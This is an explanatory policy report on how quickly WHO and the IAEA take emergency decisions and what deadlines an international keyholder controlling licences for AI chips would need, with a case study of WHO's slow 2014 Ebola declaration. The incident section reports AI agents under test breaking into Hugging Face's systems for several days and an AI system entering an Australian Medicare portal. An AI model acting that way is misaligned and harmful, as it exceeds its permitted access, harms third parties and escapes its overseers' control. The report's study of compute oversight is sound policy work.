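# How fast international bodies decide in emergencies, and whether one could hold a key to AI compute

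## How international bodies take emergency decisions, and what a compute key would ask of them

International organisations sometimes have to take a formal decision about a danger that is still growing. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, decides whether a disease outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a status that sets off a coordinated response. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the undertaking to keep nuclear material out of weapons. In the last few years, engineers and policy researchers have proposed that an international body could hold one of the keys that large sets of AI chips would need to run. It would have to grant or refuse permission repeatedly, sometimes at short notice. Nobody has tried this, so the nearest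 evidence on whether such a body could act in time is the record of existing ones.

WHO's speed in declaring emergencies has varied widely. It declared the West African Ebola epidemic a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) in August 2014, 138 days after first reporting the outbreak. In May 2026 it declared a PHEIC over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda 2 days after a laboratory had confirmed the virus. These counts are comparable because each starts at about the time WHO made the outbreak public, but both omit the time before that. In 2026, WHO had received an alert about an unknown and deadly illness on 5 May, according to its outbreak notice (WHO 2026). The declaration came 12 days later, on 17 May, or 11 days later if it is dated to 16 May, as in the notice. The first patient WHO knows of fell ill on 24 April. The US Centers for Disease Control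 and Prevention estimated that the true first case occurred around 1 April, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026), which would put the declaration more than six weeks after the outbreak began.

### Six steps from danger to effect

An emergency decision passes through detection, notification and checking, convening, advice, formal decision, and effect. Different people act at each step, and the international body controls only some of the steps.

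Detection happens when a nurse, an inspector or an instrument picks up a sign that something is wrong. In 2026 the provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola kit and found nothing, because the country's most widely available tests do not reliably detect Bundibugyo virus, the species causing the disease. Samples then had to travel to the national institute in Kinshasa. By the time the outbreak was announced, there were 246 suspected cases, which Think Global Health calculates was five times the size of the West African outbreak when health officials announced it in March 2014. WHO's notice reports a four-week detection gap, although its dates for the first symptoms and the laboratory result are about three weeks apart.

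In the notification and checking step, the affected state or another source alerts the body, and its permanent staff, the Secretariat, check whether the report is true. The International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on outbreaks, oblige states to notify WHO of events that meet set criteria. At the IAEA, the Secretariat's own inspectors often give the first warning. Checking can be slow even when everyone cooperates. Of the 12 days that WHO needed in 2026, ten passed between the alert and laboratory confirmation.

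Convening means bringing together the people whose advice or votes the rules require. For WHO, these are the outside experts on an Emergency Committee. For the IAEA, they are the 35 states on its Board of Governors, whose delegates usually need instructions from their capitals. The next step is advice. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) describes how the Emergency Committee reviews the data on the disease, the risk of spread across borders and the adequacy of the national response, then advises WHO's Director-General on whether the event meets the criteria and what states should do about it. This advice is not binding. At the IAEA, the Secretariat's technical report serves a similar purpose for the Board.

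At WHO, the Director-General alone makes the formal decision. At the IAEA, the Board does, and it may have to make two decisions, one that a state is in non-compliance and another to refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

A decision takes effect when it changes something outside the meeting room. A PHEIC allows WHO to release emergency money, send teams and coordinate surveillance, but national authorities do most of the work of finding and isolating patients. WHO published its formal recommendations to states in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) on 22 May, five days after the declaration. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commended Uganda, which had found no new cases since 16 July, and expressed grave concern at the epidemic's rapid growth in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 17 November WHO (2026) had reports of more than 11,000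 cases and 5,400 deaths. One declaration covered both countries from the same day, so its speed cannot explain the difference between them. Armed conflict and displacement in Ituri province and the size of the outbreak at detection are likelier causes.

### Why a fast vote cannot make up for a slow start

In a hypothetical case, a storage tank begins to leak solvent into a river that six states share. A river commission with a small secretariat and a panel of chemists can order every town downstream to close its water intakes. The solvent will reach the first intake on day 14.

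| Step | Days taken | Day on which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a laboratory downstream notices the solvent | 9 | 9 |
| Notification and checking: the government tells the commission on day 11, and the secretariat tests fresh samples | 4 | 13 |
| Convening: the chemists and the six delegates assemble | 3 | 16 |
| Advice: the chemists report | 1 | 17 |
| Formal decision: the delegates vote | 1 | 18 |
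| Effect: the towns close their intakes | 2 | 20 |

The commission's decision time, from the first warning it receives to its formal decision, is 7 days. Its time to effect, from that warning to the first practical change, is 9 days. The intakes close six days too late, even though both times look reasonable. An instant vote would save one day. If the commission assembled, heard the chemists and voted within an hour, the intakes would close on about day 15, still after the solvent had arrived. A river sensor that cut detection from nine days to two would close them in time, on day 13, even if every later step took just as long.

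The total time is the sum of the steps only if each step waits for the one before. The commission could summon its delegates while the laboratory was still working, so that the two steps overlapped. A body can also change the order, as WHO did in 2026, when the Director-General declared the emergency before convening the Emergency Committee. This removes the wait for the committee to convene and advise, but it doesn't shorten detection, checking or the time towns need to close their valves.

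### Where political pressure enters

The affected state has the most leverage early on. It usually knows first, controls access to the site and the samples, and has the most to lose from an announcement. The Regulations also require the Director-General to consult it before declaring a PHEIC. In the May declaration, published as WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he thanked the two governments for their "frankness" about the risk to other countries, which suggests that he did not take it for granted. Evaborhene attributes the delays over Ebola in West Africa, and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019, to bureaucratic caution, political sensitivities and tension with national sovereignty.

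Powerful members can press to spare a partner embarrassment, or to have an alarm raised that justifies measures of their own. At the IAEA the governments that press also vote. At WHO they can only lobby the Director-General, the Secretariat and the experts, though a government that pays a large part of the budget has some leverage. Pressure to hurry may also come from another organisation. In August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a continental emergency after 17,541 cases and 517 deaths in 13 member states, and WHO declared a PHEIC later the same month. Evaborhene leaves open whether the first declaration influenced the second. He judges the African procedure faster, but he argues for African authority over such decisions and had only one declaration to go on.

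Both the affected state and its trading partners worry about economic harm. In its May 2026 declaration, WHO told all other countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures damage local economies and drive people to unmonitored crossings. WHO cannot enforce this advice, so a government that reports an outbreak faces the risk that its neighbours will ignore it. Sensible precautions are disruptive too. WHO (2026) thanked Uganda for postponing its annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people.

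Officials also fear being blamed for a false alarm. Critics accused WHO of overreacting when it mobilised quickly against H1N1 influenza in 2009, and of waiting too long over Ebola five years later. Officials are easier to blame for declaring a needless emergency than for declaring a real one late, because the harm from a needless one is visible within months and people know who made the decision. The deaths that an earlier declaration would have prevented can only be estimated, and people will argue about the estimate for years.

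### What compute authorization is

"Compute" means processing power. Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text, images or other data. They count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers with a decimal point. One chip would take too long, so developers gather thousands of specialised chips in one place. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that data centres on this scale use too much power and land to hide. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compute also attracts regulators because exporters can deny advanced chips to a buyer, and because operations can be counted in a way that training data and algorithms cannot. The European Union's AI Act already relies on counting operations, since it attaches extra duties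 to models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

A developer might avoid reporting a training run by splitting it among many sites, each below the reporting threshold. Rahman modelled this kind of training and recommends compulsory registration of clusters above set limits of speed or memory.

Compute authorization would go further than registration. A large set of AI chips would not run, or would not run a given job, without permission. The most detailed design is in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). A stop signal cannot reliably reach a chip if its location is unknown and its owner has shielded it and cut it off from the internet, so Petrie's chip would stop unless it kept receiving permission.

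A small circuit on the chip, which Petrie calls a security block, generates a long random number. The chip's owner sends the number to the authorizer, who signs it with a secret key and returns the result as a licence. If the signature matches a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, the block raises a counter. Every operation lowers the counter by one, and at zero the block stops performing some essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or the routing of data. The counter starts from zero whenever the chip powers on. Since a licence fits only one random number, the owner cannot use it twice. Petrie would put thousands of these blocks on each chip, in less than 1% of its area, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip itself.

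*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such a licence to a temporary password, and says that a chip might keep running at reduced capacity after its licence expires instead of shutting down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a narrower version, in which one or more authorities sign for a particular training run, for instance after the developer passes an audit.

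The keyholders are the parties whose approval counts. Petrie suggests a quorum, so that several independent keyholders must cooperate to produce a licence. His main reason is to protect against theft, since a thief with one key could do nothing, but a quorum would also let several governments share control, or governments and an international body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a national regulator or a treaty body set quotas and approve or deny each renewal, based on current risk and the operator's compliance with safety rules.

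An international body's workload would depend on the amount of compute at which the rules begin to apply, and proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Those four would prohibit training above thresholds that range a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Licensing or monitoring would start at 10^22 FLOP in the strictest proposal and at 10^25 in two others. A body using the lowest threshold would receive many more applications, most of them for harmless training runs.

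### Granting and withholding

Keyholders must act to grant an expiring licence, but they can withhold one by doing nothing. If any three of five keyholders can produce a licence, three must receive the request, decide and sign. The blocking group, the smallest number of members who can prevent a decision by withholding support, is also three. It falls to two if the rules require four signatures. If they require all five, a single keyholder who is opposed, asleep or waiting for instructions stops the chips.

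This reverses the effect of delay. When WHO or the IAEA's Board fails to decide, the outbreak or nuclear programme continues without any formal response, so a government that wants nothing done benefits from delay. With a compute key, delay hurts the operator who wants to carry on, because the chips stop once their allowance runs out. Companies with idle data centres, and the states that host them, would then press the keyholders to sign.

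Withholding a licence also takes effect with a delay, because the licence already on the chip stays valid until the end of the licence lifetime, the period that one authorization covers. Petrie assumes roughly daily renewal in most of his calculations, but he also recommends validity periods of several days, to leave time to restore a broken connection by satellite or carry storage devices to the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for licences limited by clock time or by number of operations. If the limit is a number of operations, a chip that does little work keeps its permission longer.

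### What exists and what is only a proposal

No AI chip on the market works under a licence of this kind from an international body, and Petrie's paper describes only a design. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing compute on a scale from deployable to speculative. He placed on-chip metering, the counting these licences depend on, among those that still need research and development. Nvidia's H100 chip does contain counters of operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware, the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop proper metering, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. A firmware update might bring licences to existing chips much sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify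 International Agreements About AI Development* describes this only as possible, and Petrie, who had earlier proposed this approach himself, warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat it.

The systems that companies and governments have built, or are close to requiring, deal with the location of chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports where its chips are and how they are running. Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI chips, on 30 November 2026, but gave no date by which they must comply, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. It cannot switch any of them off. Nvidia left that power out to allay fears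 of a manufacturer's kill switch, according to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

American law is moving in the same direction. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set up location checks for advanced chips, require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, and order a study of further safeguards (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). None of these provisions creates a licence that expires. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), which Congress had not yet passed.

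Remote disabling of chips has little public history. In the newspaper column *Kill switch*, Sharma (2026) found no widely documented case of a chipmaker acknowledging that it had shut down customers' chips over an export violation. According to Ansari, international schemes are still at the stage of concepts and early negotiation. Petrie leaves open who would give authorization, but mentions domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement as candidates.

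## How fast a decision on AI compute would have to be

Governments might ask an international keyholder to stop chips that are already running, to refuse a planned training run or deployment, or to give urgent permission to a legitimate user. A day's delay could be decisive when stopping chips or granting urgent permission, but it would seldom matter for a run that has not started, so a single deadline would not suit all three requests. Each deadline has to cover the time a decision takes to have effect, including any time left on the existing licence.

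### Stopping a seizure of power

A faction in the army or government, or a leader who refuses to leave office, could use a large cluster of AI chips to produce propaganda, watch opponents or do work that officials would refuse. A compute key would help only if it stopped the cluster while the struggle for power was still undecided. None of the coups below is known to have depended on AI, so they are only a rough guide to how much time there would be.

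Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. They found 457 attempts and classed 227 as successful, meaning that the perpetrators held power for at least seven days. They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but researchers can check it. Judging whether the plotters got the government they wanted would require knowing their motives. Powell and Thyne did not report how long attempts lasted, and plotters may have won long before the seven days are up. They still use the rule. When they added the attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their online data, they promised to code its outcome within a week.

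The failed coup in Niger was over in less than a day. According to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026), the first shots were fired at about 1 a.m., and the presidential guard, with Russian help, recaptured the air base in the early evening, roughly 17 hours later. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) mentions only several hours of clashes. In Bolivia, troops loyal to a general tried to storm the presidential palace on 26 June 2024, and the attempt failed within hours, according to *Can Bolivia Ever Escape the Coup Trap?* (Chin and Wright, 2024).

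South Korea's president declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and lifted it at 04:30 the next morning, after the National Assembly voted against it. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes cases like this, in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers, and they removed 52 of them from their list of candidate coups. This omission matters for a compute key because a sitting leader may already control the country's data centres.

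Some coup attempts last longer. The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup removed President Gorbachev from power for three days. Junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo in February 1936, and the army as a whole turned against them only on the third and fourth days (Orbach, 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*).

All five of these attempts failed, and successful ones may be decided sooner. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, said in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook Military Coup Edition* that stronger plotters make for quicker coups. He says officers back the side they expect other officers to back, whatever their own politics, so plotters seize the broadcasters and announce that they have already won, hoping to make it true. If Singh is right, cutting off the plotters' compute in the first hours could change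 what undecided officers expect, but by the third day most of them would have chosen.

Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians, and he points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. He argues that the emperor settled the matter in Tokyo by immediately ordering the generals to put the revolt down when he heard of it, although they took three days because they wanted to avoid a battle in the capital. He and Singh disagree about the cause, but both place the turning point early.

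Information is also least reliable in those early hours. Singh warned that claims to be in control are usually premature and that plotters use journalists to spread them, and a keyholder would be reading the same reports. It may also be hard to say which government is legitimate. The regime that survived in Niger had taken power in a coup in July 2023, so a keyholder that cut off the mutineers' compute would have been protecting the leaders of an earlier coup. The rules would have to define in advance which governments count as legitimate, because nobody could settle that in one night.

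A reasonable target is to stop the chips within 24 hours of the first warning. That would have been too late in Seoul and La Paz, and probably in Niamey, but in time for the longer attempts in Moscow and Tokyo. Seven days is far too long, since Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful once its leaders have held power for that long.

### Stopping a dangerous incident

An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of how long it can take to learn that an AI system has done something dangerous. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly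 the next day. The agents had probably been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

A full account took much longer. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report within weeks. It published the report on 26 August, 46 days after the breach began, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. That analysis covered 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events leading to the incident took place, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

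If a keyholder had first learned of the attack from the public disclosure on 16 July, the attack would have ended three days earlier. Even an instant decision that day would have failed, because nobody outside OpenAI could have said whose licence to withhold. But Hugging Face knew about the attack while it was happening. If it had told the keyholder at once, the keyholder could have asked the operators of the largest clusters to check their own systems that day. If one of them had found the source, stopping its chips within 24 hours would have ended the attack about halfway through.

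In the other incident, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June. The Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Even if a keyholder had learned of it that day and decided as quickly as within 12 hours, the chips would still have run for 12 weeks after the incident. Only a duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened that delay.

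Stopping the chips after an incident has ended can still prevent another. On 20 July it was too late to protect Hugging Face, but a stop would have kept the same agents from attacking anyone else while OpenAI found out what had gone wrong. The keyholder would have had to decide without certainty, because the technical report was still five weeks away.

### Refusing a training run or a deployment

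Developers rarely publish how long their largest training runs take, and the best public figures date from 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days if all the chips ran throughout. Meta published a log of interruptions over 54 days of training its Llama 3 405B model on about 16,000 chips, but the full run was longer. Both figures suggest that a large run lasts around two months. They exclude the experiments beforehand, and Meta's log also excludes the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Runs in 2026 may be longer or shorter, because developers have more chips but also train larger models.

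The time needed to pass a legal threshold is easier to estimate. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of that speed would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would reach 10^22 operations, where the strictest proposal for licensing begins, in about four minutes. It would reach 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in just under three days, and 10^26 in about a month. It would need more than nine months to reach 10^27, the highest of the proposed limits for a ban. A body that learned of a run only when the run crossed one of the lower thresholds would have almost no time to prepare a decision.

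If each licence covers one training run, the keyholders can refuse a run by not signing. If a licence covers a whole cluster for any use, the developer can start a new run under its existing licence, and the keyholders would have to stop chips that are already running. If they took 7 days to decide and the licence then had 30 days left, the run would continue for 37 days, nearly two-thirds of a 57-day run.

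Stopping a run halfway also does less good than preventing it. Developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model so they don't lose all their work if something fails. A developer that lost permission could move the latest copy to chips outside the scheme and continue from there. The decision should therefore come before the run starts.

Thirty days from a complete application would be a workable limit for a decision. Developers take weeks or months to assemble data and reserve chips for a large run, and the body could examine the application during that time. Sixty days would be longer than the runs that DeepSeek and Meta described. The developer would have to apply at least 30 days ahead and say what it intended to train, how much compute it would use and where.

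A decision on deployment has to come before the model's release. If the developer serves the model from its own data centres, the developer or a keyholder with power over those data centres could withdraw it later. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy the model and run it on other chips, and withholding a licence from the developer then has very little effect. The 30 days could overlap with the developer's own safety testing. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, which left ample time. The delay would matter more to developers that release their models sooner after training.

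### Granting urgent permission

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If the company had needed a new licence to run this model, approval after 12 hours would have used up a quarter of those two days, and approval after a week would have come too late. The example probably overstates the need for speed, since a defender who runs one model on a few chips would probably fall below any threshold meant for large clusters. But larger users could also need a quick decision, such as a government that wants to model an epidemic or a power company whose network is under attack.

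A delay would mainly cost a commercial developer money. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or about $34 million for a week and $290 million for 60 days. The training run itself would normally survive. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training, nearly eight a day, but kept the chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time because it saved its progress often. A lapsed licence would be much like one of these interruptions, except that engineers could not fix it and it might last for days.

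Frequent approvals raise the risk of a stoppage even if delays are rare. If one renewal in a thousand arrived late, a 57-day run on one-day licences would have a 5.5% chance of stopping at least once. With seven-day licences, the chance would be under 1%. How long each approval takes to collect depends on the number of keyholders and how they sign.

Wrongly granting urgent permission does less harm than wrongly stopping chips, provided that the permission is short. A user wrongly approved for one day gets at most a day of compute, whereas wrongly stopping a hospital's computers does harm until somebody reverses the decision. A body could therefore grant a one-day licence after briefly checking who the applicant is, and finish the other checks while the chips run. Six hours would be a sensible limit for the brief check, since a defender facing a two-day attack would then wait for at most an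 eighth of it.

### How the licence lifetime adds to the delay

Let D be the decision time, L the licence lifetime, and R the time left on the licence when the decision comes. If licences renew unless someone stops them, the time to effect is D + R, because a licence already on the chip stays valid until it expires. The decision can come at any point in a licence's life, so R averages half of L and is never more than L.

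If licences lapse unless the keyholders renew them, a deadlock stops the chips when the current licence runs out. For licences of length L, this happens on average L/2 after the first warning, and at most L after it. The time the keyholders take to decide doesn't affect this delay, as long as they withhold renewal while they argue.

If a user turns out to have done nothing wrong, their chips still stand idle from when the licence expires until the keyholders clear the user. If D is longer than L, the average idle time is D − L/2. If D is shorter than L, the licence expires during the deliberations with probability D/L, and the chips are then idle for D/2 on average, so the overall average is D²/(2L). The table shows average times, with the longest possible time to effect in brackets.

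| Licence lifetime | Decision time | Time to effect if licences renew unless stopped | Time to effect if licences lapse unless renewed | Idle time for an innocent user if licences lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day (1.5 days) | 12 hours (1 day) | 3 hours |
| 1 day | 7 days | 7.5 days (8 days) | 12 hours (1 day) | 6.5 days |
| 1 day | 60 days | 60.5 days (61 days) | 12 hours (1 day) | 59.5 days |
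| 7 days | 12 hours | 4 days (7.5 days) | 3.5 days (7 days) | 26 minutes |
| 7 days | 7 days | 10.5 days (14 days) | 3.5 days (7 days) | 3.5 days |
| 7 days | 60 days | 63.5 days (67 days) | 3.5 days (7 days) | 56.5 days |
| 30 days | 12 hours | 15.5 days (30.5 days) | 15 days (30 days) | 6 minutes |
| 30 days | 7 days | 22 days (37 days) | 15 days (30 days) | 20 hours |
| 30 days | 60 days | 75 days (90 days) | 15 days (30 days) | 45 days |

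Deciding within 12 hours helps a keyholder little if licences last 30 days, because the chips keep running for two weeks on average and a month at worst. A keyholder that takes 60 days is too slow if licences renew automatically, however long they last. If licences lapse by default instead, a 60-day decision leaves an innocent user's chips idle for 45 to 59.5 days.

If licences renew automatically, chips are guaranteed to stop within 24 hours only if the decision time (D) and the licence length (L) add up to 24 hours or less. A 12-hour decision would allow a licence of at most 12 hours, half the roughly daily period that Petrie assumes, and each cluster would need 730 licences a year. If licences lapse by default, one-day licences would meet the same target with 365 a year.

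The calculation assumes that a licence is limited by clock time. If it is limited by a number of operations instead, R can exceed L, because an operator who expected trouble could save the allowance by leaving chips idle. But the counter in Petrie's design returns to zero when a chip restarts, so a government that still controlled the electricity supply could end a licence early by briefly cutting the power, though during a coup the plotters might control the supply.

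### The three deadlines

| Decision | Longest decision time | When it must take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop chips in use for a seizure of power or a dangerous incident | 12 hours from the first warning | Within 24 hours of the first warning |
| Refuse a planned training run or deployment | 30 days from a complete application | Before the run starts or the developer releases the model |
| Grant urgent permission to a legitimate user | 6 hours from the request | As soon as the licence reaches the chips, for one day |

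The 24-hour limit on stopping a seizure of power has the weakest support, because it rests on a handful of failed attempts chosen because their timing is known. None of them used AI in a way that resembles the danger the key is meant to prevent. A leader who used AI to tighten control over months might never set off an alarm that starts the 24 hours. Someone could test the limit by timing the 227 successful coups in Powell and Thyne's original data, from the first move to the end of resistance. If most were over within six hours, a keyholder would need a different tool, such as a licence that lapses automatically when a government declares martial law.

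The 24 hours for incidents are based on the length of the two-day Hugging Face attack, and the six hours for urgent permission come from the same case. Another attack could be over in an hour or go unnoticed for months, as the Australian one nearly did. The estimate that training runs last two months is also uncertain, since it relies on two developers and is about two years old. An error there would do less harm, because the body has to decide before a run begins, whatever its length.

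## Why WHO took until August 2014 to declare Ebola an emergency

On 23 March 2014 WHO announced that Ebola had caused months of mysterious deaths in Guinea's forest region and its capital, Conakry. Margaret Chan, then the Director-General, declared a PHEIC 138 days later, on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The Emergency Committee took two of those days, and the other 136 passed before Chan convened it. Leaked documents record some of what her staff told each other, and her, before then.

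### From the announcement to the declaration

*Emails* (Cheng and Satter, 2015) describes documents obtained by the Associated Press. On 25 March 2014, WHO's Africa director received a memo about the outbreak, which already looked unusual because Ebola had never appeared in Guinea before, health workers were dying, and there were reports of infections in Liberia and Sierra Leone. In mid-April, after at least 100 deaths in Guinea, Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, asked Geneva for half a dozen experienced responders under the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". Another official, Stella Chungong, wrote that WHO would have to change course drastically to control the outbreak.

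WHO sent Pierre Formenty, one of its leading Ebola specialists. His teams found patients all over Conakry with no known link to other cases, and he concluded that part of the epidemic was hidden. But recorded cases fell from late April, and by mid-May many of the foreign experts had left. Cases then rose again, and by early June the epidemic was the largest Ebola outbreak on record.

On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Sylvie Briand, the head of the pandemic and epidemic diseases department in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring a global emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June she, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent Chan a memo arguing against a declaration. They warned that even convening a committee to discuss one "could be seen as a hostile act".

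| Date in 2014 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | WHO announces Ebola in Guinea | 0 |
| 25 March | WHO's Africa director receives the first memo | 2 |
| Mid-April | Staff in Africa ask Geneva for experienced responders | About 23 |
| 4 June | Geneva learns that senior staff in Africa propose a declaration | 73 |
| 10 June | Briand, Fukuda and others send Chan the "hostile act" memo | 79 |
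| 20 July | A passenger ill with Ebola lands in Lagos, Nigeria | 119 |
| 24 July | WHO raises the outbreak to its highest internal grade | 123 |
| 30 July | The head of Médecins Sans Frontières urges Chan to declare | 129 |
| 6 August | The Emergency Committee meets | 136 |
| 7 August | The committee finishes its discussions | 137 |
| 8 August | Chan declares a PHEIC | 138 |

The staff's proposal reached Geneva after 73 days. The committee first met 63 days later, and Chan declared an emergency two days after that. According to WHO, the committee met by teleconference for four and a half hours on the first day, when officials from Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria joined an information session, and for five and a half hours on the second. Nobody had to travel, so meeting logistics cannot explain the 63-day wait. If Chan had convened the committee on 4 June and it had worked at the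 same speed, she could have declared an emergency on 6 June.

### Fear of offending governments

The memo of 10 June is the clearest evidence that politics played a part. Cases were expected soon in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but the memo still advised Chan to treat the epidemic as a problem for the subregion, for fear that a declaration would make it harder for WHO to work with the affected governments. Officials also worried that a declaration could damage those countries' economies and that Saudi Arabia might further restrict travel for the October pilgrimage to Mecca.

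Guinea's government gave WHO officials reason to be careful. Its health ministry shared only confirmed cases and deaths, not suspected ones. Formenty wrote in a trip report that the aim was to make the outbreak look smaller and reassure foreigners working in the mines. A government spokesman told the Associated Press that officials had never tried to hide the outbreak's scope. In June WHO sent Briand to persuade the government to be more open. The dispute became public when the government criticised WHO for publishing different figures.

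The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts whom Chan appointed at the request of WHO's Executive Board, reached a similar view. Its chair was Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain. The panel attributed the delay partly to WHO's reluctance to challenge governments and its worries about trade, and mentioned the criticism of WHO for declaring an emergency over influenza in 2009. Senior officials also seem to have hoped that good diplomacy would be enough. But the panel listed these causes alongside poor data and weak health systems without ranking them. Stocking said the panel had not set out to blame anybody, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*.

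The documents show that senior officials gave Chan political reasons not to hold even a meeting, but they don't show how much those reasons influenced her. She declined to be interviewed by the Associated Press. At least one reason was also practical, because WHO's teams depended on the Guinean government's cooperation and an angry ministry could have made the outbreak harder to control.

The worry about economic harm was justified. During the epidemic, more than 40 countries, nearly a quarter of WHO's members, went beyond its recommendations and significantly interfered with international traffic. The affected countries suffered economically, and the barriers kept out some of the staff and supplies they needed. But delaying the declaration did not spare them, because foreign workers were already leaving by early June, according to the Associated Press' *Emails*, a shorter version of the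 same investigation. Cheng and Satter report that neighbouring countries also restricted travel as the epidemic spread that summer.

### WHO's own explanation

WHO denied that politics had played any role. Its spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, said reporters had misinterpreted the documents (CTV News). She did not answer when reporters asked how they should have read the documents (Medical Xpress, 2015).

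WHO gave a different reason in talking points it drafted afterwards. It said people moved so freely between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone that the virus's spread among them did not show a wider danger. WHO wanted to see whether countries without such constant movement across their borders were at risk. Harris said the virus reached such a country only in July, when a Liberian passenger took it to Nigeria by air.

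The June memo had already described the outbreak as subregional, so WHO did not make up this argument afterwards. But the test in the Regulations is whether a disease endangers other states through international spread, and it makes no exception for neighbouring states. Christopher Stokes, general director of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), found it strange to deny that an epidemic in three countries was international. Tom Frieden, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July, 11 days before the passenger landed.

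Even if WHO was right about the borders, its argument explains only part of the delay, because the committee first met 17 days after the passenger reached Lagos. The argument also gives a reason not to declare an emergency, but no reason to keep the question from the committee, whose job is to advise on such doubts.

### A disease that experts thought they knew

Many specialists also believed Ebola was a local problem they knew how to contain. About two dozen earlier outbreaks had infected some 2,200 people, mostly in remote parts of central Africa. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* (Siedner, Gostin and colleagues, 2015) notes that health workers had brought earlier epidemics under control within 18 weeks. Ebola had attracted funding and alarm in the 1990s as a possible weapon, but by 2014 it was a low global health priority, and no licensed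 vaccine or drug existed.

Experts outside WHO shared this confidence. In May 2014 David Heymann, a former senior WHO official who had worked on several Ebola outbreaks, told a meeting in London that the virus was too deadly to keep spreading if hospitals followed proper hygiene. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola expert at the CDC, came home from Guinea that month believing that cases had peaked. In Sierra Leone, officials from WHO and MSF had reassured a government task force that Ebola had never caused a major outbreak in a city.

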